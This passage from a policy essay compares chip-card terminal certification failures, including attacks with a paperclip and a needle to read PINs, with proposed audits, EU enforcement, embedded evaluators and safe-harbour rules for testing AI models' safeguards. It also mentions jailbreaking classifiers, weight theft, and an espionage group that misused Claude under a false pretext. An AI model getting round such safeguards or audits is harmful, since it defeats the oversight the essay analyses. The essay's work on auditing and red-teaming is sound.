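Criminals could no longer copy cards as easily, so many of them probably moved online, where the chip does not help. Some of the increase would have happened anyway because people were shopping online more. Britain, which adopted chip cards earlier, had a similar experience. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) reports that counterfeiting fell within Britain, but criminals used copied British cards abroad. Losses from counterfeit cards reached £72.3 million in the first half of 2007, 37% more than a year earlier.

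The American shift also hurt shops that had tried to comply. Some had bought chip readers but could not use them until the payment industry certified their systems, and a group of retailers sued over the fraud costs they bore while waiting. AI developers could face a similar wait for outside safety auditors before the White House's 31 December deadline for hiring them.

### Certified terminals and a paperclip

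Chip card terminals in British shops had to pass security tests. Drimer and colleagues bought two widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, online for less than $20 each. Both had passed Visa's evaluation, which required a terminal to meet one of several requirements. One was that inserting a device that steals PINs had to cost more than $25,000 or take more than ten hours.

Neither terminal met any of them. The Ingenico had a compartment at the back for optional cards, where a customer would not notice tampering. The researchers pushed a bent paperclip through a hole inside it and touched the line that carried data from the customer's card. On the Dione, they drilled a hole less than a millimetre wide and inserted a needle. Both attacks let them read the card details and the PIN, which is enough to make a working magnetic-stripe copy. With practice, they could make the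 connection in minutes. They repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for the BBC, with the owner's consent, and obtained a journalist's PIN without setting off the terminal's alarm.

The Ingenico terminal contained a mesh of fine wires to detect drilling, and both terminals protected the banks' encryption keys fairly well, but they protected customers' details badly. Shops bought the terminals from a bank-approved list, and customers, who had no say in the choice, often got the blame for fraud. A frontier developer might likewise guard its own valuable weights much better than it guards against misuse that harms other people.

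APACS, the British banks' trade association, denied that the evaluations were defective and refused to withdraw the terminals. It said that tampering was harder than the researchers described and that few terminals had been compromised. The researchers knew of two criminal cases in which prosecutors accused people of stealing sums of at least ten million. We cannot infer from two faulty models how often certification fails in general, but more than 200 types of terminal had gone on sale in Europe, and this was the first published evaluation.

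### How manufacturers pay for certification

The Ingenico terminal had also passed an evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international framework for judging the security of computer products. The process starts with a protection profile, which describes the attacks that a type of product should withstand. A licensed laboratory then checks the product against the profile. For full certification, a national body such as GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, also oversees the laboratory's work.

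The manufacturer chooses the laboratory and pays it. As Drimer and colleagues point out, the manufacturer will prefer one that is cheap and easy to satisfy. Strict laboratories therefore lose customers to lenient ones, and competition can lower the quality of testing as well as the price.

National bodies can in principle withdraw a bad laboratory's licence, but the researchers knew of no case in which one had done so. Withdrawing a licence would cast doubt on every product the laboratory had approved. Governments might also worry about driving the work to another country.

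The protection profile can be as weak as the laboratory. Anyone can write one and pay a laboratory to evaluate it. A profile for cash machines contained the words "elected not to include any security policy". A product can comply fully with such a profile and still be easy to break into.

GCHQ told the researchers that the Ingenico terminal was Common Criteria "evaluated" but not "certified". APACS had approved it based on a secret report and would not name the laboratory or the country that had licensed the laboratory. GCHQ had therefore not overseen the evaluation, and it did not object to the word "evaluated". A shopkeeper would be unlikely to know the difference. AI companies' claims that outsiders have "tested" or "assessed" a model can be just as ambiguous unless the law defines those words.

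Drimer and colleagues also suspected that the requirement was impossible to meet. A criminal could slide a very thin circuit into the card slot and read the data there, and they doubted any small, cheap terminal could prevent this. If they were right, every approval was bound to be wrong. A law that required vendors to certify their models as impossible to jailbreak would have the same fault.

The researchers wanted evaluations to include a reward of $10,000 or $100,000, depending on the level of assurance, for each flaw that anyone found afterwards. This would give people outside the manufacturer's control a reason to look. Some AI companies already pay such rewards voluntarily, but a company that runs its own scheme can decide what counts as a flaw. A compulsory scheme for access locks would need someone else to judge the claims.

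Leaving all testing to the government would remove the manufacturer's choice of tester. The US government tried this in the 1980s under the Orange Book, its standard for secure computers, and evaluations were often so slow that products were outdated by the time they passed. Frontier models change much faster than those computers did.

### Who would test AI companies' locks

Four arrangements now in force, promised or due to begin give different answers to the questions that certification raises:

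| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the tester | What the tester may see | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits, from January 2028 | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary, without redactions | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| California S.B. 53 | The developer, if it wants an outside tester | Whatever the developer allows | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation |
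| European Commission requests and evaluations | The Commission | Documents the developer has to provide, and the model itself if the Commission evaluates it | Required fixes, limits on sale, a recall, or a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| Evaluators embedded in a company by voluntary promise | Presumably the developer | Potentially about as much as an employee | No legal penalty |

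### Illinois: auditors hired by the developer

Under the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large frontier developers must register and pay fees from 1 January 2027. They must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor starting a year later.

The Act guards against the problems of the Common Criteria in several ways. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. Its report must describe its methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must then publish the report, with any redactions the Act allows.

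Still, the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. A firm that earns most of its income from one developer has a reason to keep that developer happy, even if neither owns shares in the other. Assigning auditors at random, as Anthropic has proposed, would deal with this better, but the Illinois Act does not require it.

The auditor can read the unredacted framework, but the developer may require it to do so on the premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. The Act does not expressly give the auditor a right to attack the locks. The auditor's main job is to check whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks, which include following its own framework. If a framework requires two people to approve every transfer of weights, an auditor could confirm that they do so without anyone trying to steal the weights.

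*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong about New York's law, compares this kind of audit to a detective checking only whether a suspect's alibi is consistent. It argues that assessors should also repeat the developer's tests of what its model can do, and attack the safeguards to see whether they hold. The criticism is fair, but an honest consistency check is still useful, since Anderson's bankers would have benefited from someone asking where the laptop came from.

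The state may learn less than the auditor because, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The developer can remove whatever it needs to protect its cybersecurity, so passages about a weak lock are among the most likely to be removed. However, the Act exempts any unredacted report "in the possession of the Agency or the Attorney General" from public-records requests, which suggests that its drafters expected officials to obtain some.

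A bad audit does not by itself lead to a penalty. The Attorney General has to sue, and can do so if a developer breaks its own framework, skips the audit or makes a false statement about its compliance. The maximum penalty for a repeated violation is $3 million, much less than the $35 million it would take to change the vendor's decision in the invented example. Penalties for many violations could add up to more.

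Victims cannot sue under the Act, but it leaves other laws in place, so they could still sue for negligence, and an audit report might help their case. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns developers that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. It advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which lets a client keep some communications with its lawyers secret.

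A company that has read about a weak lock in its own audit will find it hard to claim ignorance later. This gives developers a strong reason to fix weak locks, but also a reason to hire auditors who write vaguely. Lawmakers could reduce the second incentive by giving some protection from penalties only to developers that promptly fix what an auditor finds.

Other governments are considering similar audits. DLA Piper notes that a bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the auditors, and that Virginia has told officials to study the idea. Licensing could keep out incompetent firms, but the Common Criteria laboratories were licensed too. It would improve audits only if officials were willing to revoke licences.

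### California: putting "trust but verify" into practice

California's S.B. 53 does not require audits, and the Attorney General may struggle to find out whether a developer has broken its own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without strong outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in egregious cases. ARI quotes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped the law, as saying that "transparency alone is insufficient" because tobacco companies misled the public despite the available evidence.

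Ziosi and colleagues agree in their November 2026 report that California needs stronger institutions for evaluating AI. They are more hopeful about the law, and argue that early decisions about how to apply it will shape how the state manages these risks for years. California has to decide, for example, how officials should sort through incident reports and how detailed frameworks should be. A framework that limits how many people can open the weights to 50, rather than vaguely promising to restrict access, would give an auditor a number to check.

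California is also trying to make it easier for businesses to find outside assessors, according to CIO Dive. A person interviewed for the article calls this a first step towards a system in which more companies have to undergo audits, or at least expect to. A directory of assessors would help developers that want a serious test, but it would also help those that want a lenient one unless the state recorded which assessors had missed serious faults.

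### Brussels: questions a developer has to answer

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. By 26 August, it had sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. The other, about safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models, among others. In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

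The security questions are directly about access locks. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission wants evidence of:

- how developers protect their models and buildings
- how they would stop a person or another AI system from stealing a model
- what access they give to outside evaluators, and whether they act on the evaluators' safety recommendations
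- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The Commission can fine a developer that ignores its questions or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In Illinois, by contrast, the state receives a report that the developer has already redacted. But even a truthful and complete answer to the Commission is still the developer's own description of its locks.

If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. The Act lets it appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other means, including the source code. The developer does not choose these experts, so it cannot pick a lenient one. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments for testing the most advanced models. Such tests can show whether a jailbreak works, but not whether a spy could steal the weights from the developer's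 own data centre.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical discussions with developers its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. These informal talks may solve a problem faster than a legal case, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has fixed its lock or only reassured officials.

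The European penalties are large enough to matter. They include fines, compulsory measures to reduce risk, and orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) calls these powers significant. Officials can use them before a disaster, so this arrangement is the closest of the four to the yearly penalty that persuades the vendor in the example. The penalties' effect will depend on how often the Commission checks for weak locks and how well it can recognise them.

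### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. An evaluator who spends months at a developer can see how people use a lock in practice. They may notice that engineers prop open a secure door or that a forgotten server holds a copy of the weights, problems that an annual auditor could easily miss.

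Embedded evaluators can also become too friendly with the people they work beside, and a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. US bank regulators kept examiners inside the largest banks for years before the 2008 financial crisis, and the examiners did not prevent it. Embedded evaluators would be more useful if their contracts let them report serious faults to a regulator without the company's permission, and if the company did not pay them directly.

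*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale for comparing such arrangements. Its four assurance levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit, to AAL-4, continuous checks designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. Such a scale would at least make it harder to present a two-week review as equivalent to a year of close inspection. The paper finds that even the best outside assessments of AI today lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

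### When the law deters people from testing

Testers the vendor has not hired may be the most independent, but they can face legal threats. In September 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to break its proposed copy protection. A team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, said it had defeated all four of the group's watermarks. The team turned down the prize money because accepting it would have meant keeping the results secret.

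Felten's team planned to present a paper at a conference in April 2001. Shortly beforehand, a recording industry representative wrote that publication could expose the researchers to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and they withdrew the paper. The industry later said it had never intended to sue. The team sued for a ruling that it could publish, and presented the paper in August. A judge dismissed the case that November, so the researchers never got a ruling on whether publication was lawful.

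The threat relied on section 1201 of the Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, or to supply tools for doing so. A detailed research paper might count as such a tool. Copyright owners can sue for damages, and a person who breaks the law wilfully for profit can go to prison. Congress included exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but researchers may find the conditions hard to meet. The exception for security testing, for example, requires permission from the owner or operator of the computer.

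Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on bypassing a lock, but not from the ban on supplying tools to do so. One exemption already protects good-faith research on software security, but a researcher who tests a model on the vendor's servers still needs the vendor's permission. In the 2024 round, AI researchers and their supporters asked for an exemption that would let people bypass a model's safeguards to study problems such as bias and harmful answers.

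The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies that control the platforms, not from section 1201. For example, an exemption would not stop a vendor from closing the account of anyone who breaks its terms of use.

This reasoning is persuasive on the points it covers. Rewording a question to get past a classifier does not clearly bypass a lock on a copyrighted work, and US copyright generally does not protect text that a machine wrote by itself. But the refusal did not establish that jailbreaking is lawful, and a vendor could argue that its safeguards control access to the model's software, which copyright does protect. A researcher without a lawyer may decide not to risk jailbreaking a model. The current exemptions last until October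 2027, when the next round should produce new ones.

Shops that helped Drimer and colleagues similarly feared that their banks would punish them, so the researchers had to keep the shops' identities secret. Criminals could open a shop account under a false name and experiment freely. A criminal who loses an AI account can also open another, while a researcher working under their own name may lose access to the model they study.

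### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour would protect people who test a model in good faith. Longpre and colleagues proposed one in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They wanted vendors to promise not to sue researchers who followed agreed rules for reporting flaws. They also wanted protection from account suspensions, perhaps with universities or other independent bodies deciding who qualified. More than 350 people signed a letter in support. The California report made a similar recommendation in 2025, according to The Verge's *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*.

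Neither S.B. 53 nor the Illinois Act gives outside researchers this protection. Both cover certain employees who report dangers, but not a university researcher who finds a jailbreak. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal computer-crime law for good-faith security research, but the policy does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. Some vendors invite testing through their own programmes, on terms they set and can change.

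Vendors can reasonably object that attackers would claim to be researchers if a broad safe harbour kept their accounts open. The espionage group that used Claude in 2025 pretended to do legitimate security work. A safer rule would require researchers to register before testing, stay away from other people's systems, and tell the vendor about a serious flaw before publishing it. The vendor could still pause an account during an apparent attack, but it would have to explain the decision to an independent reviewer and restore access if the work was genuine.

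A safe harbour of this kind would help with jailbreaks, because researchers can look for them through an ordinary account. It could not sensibly cover the locks on weights, because it would then protect strangers who broke into a data centre and said they were testing it. An outsider can test those locks only if the developer agrees or the law gives an official tester the right to do so.
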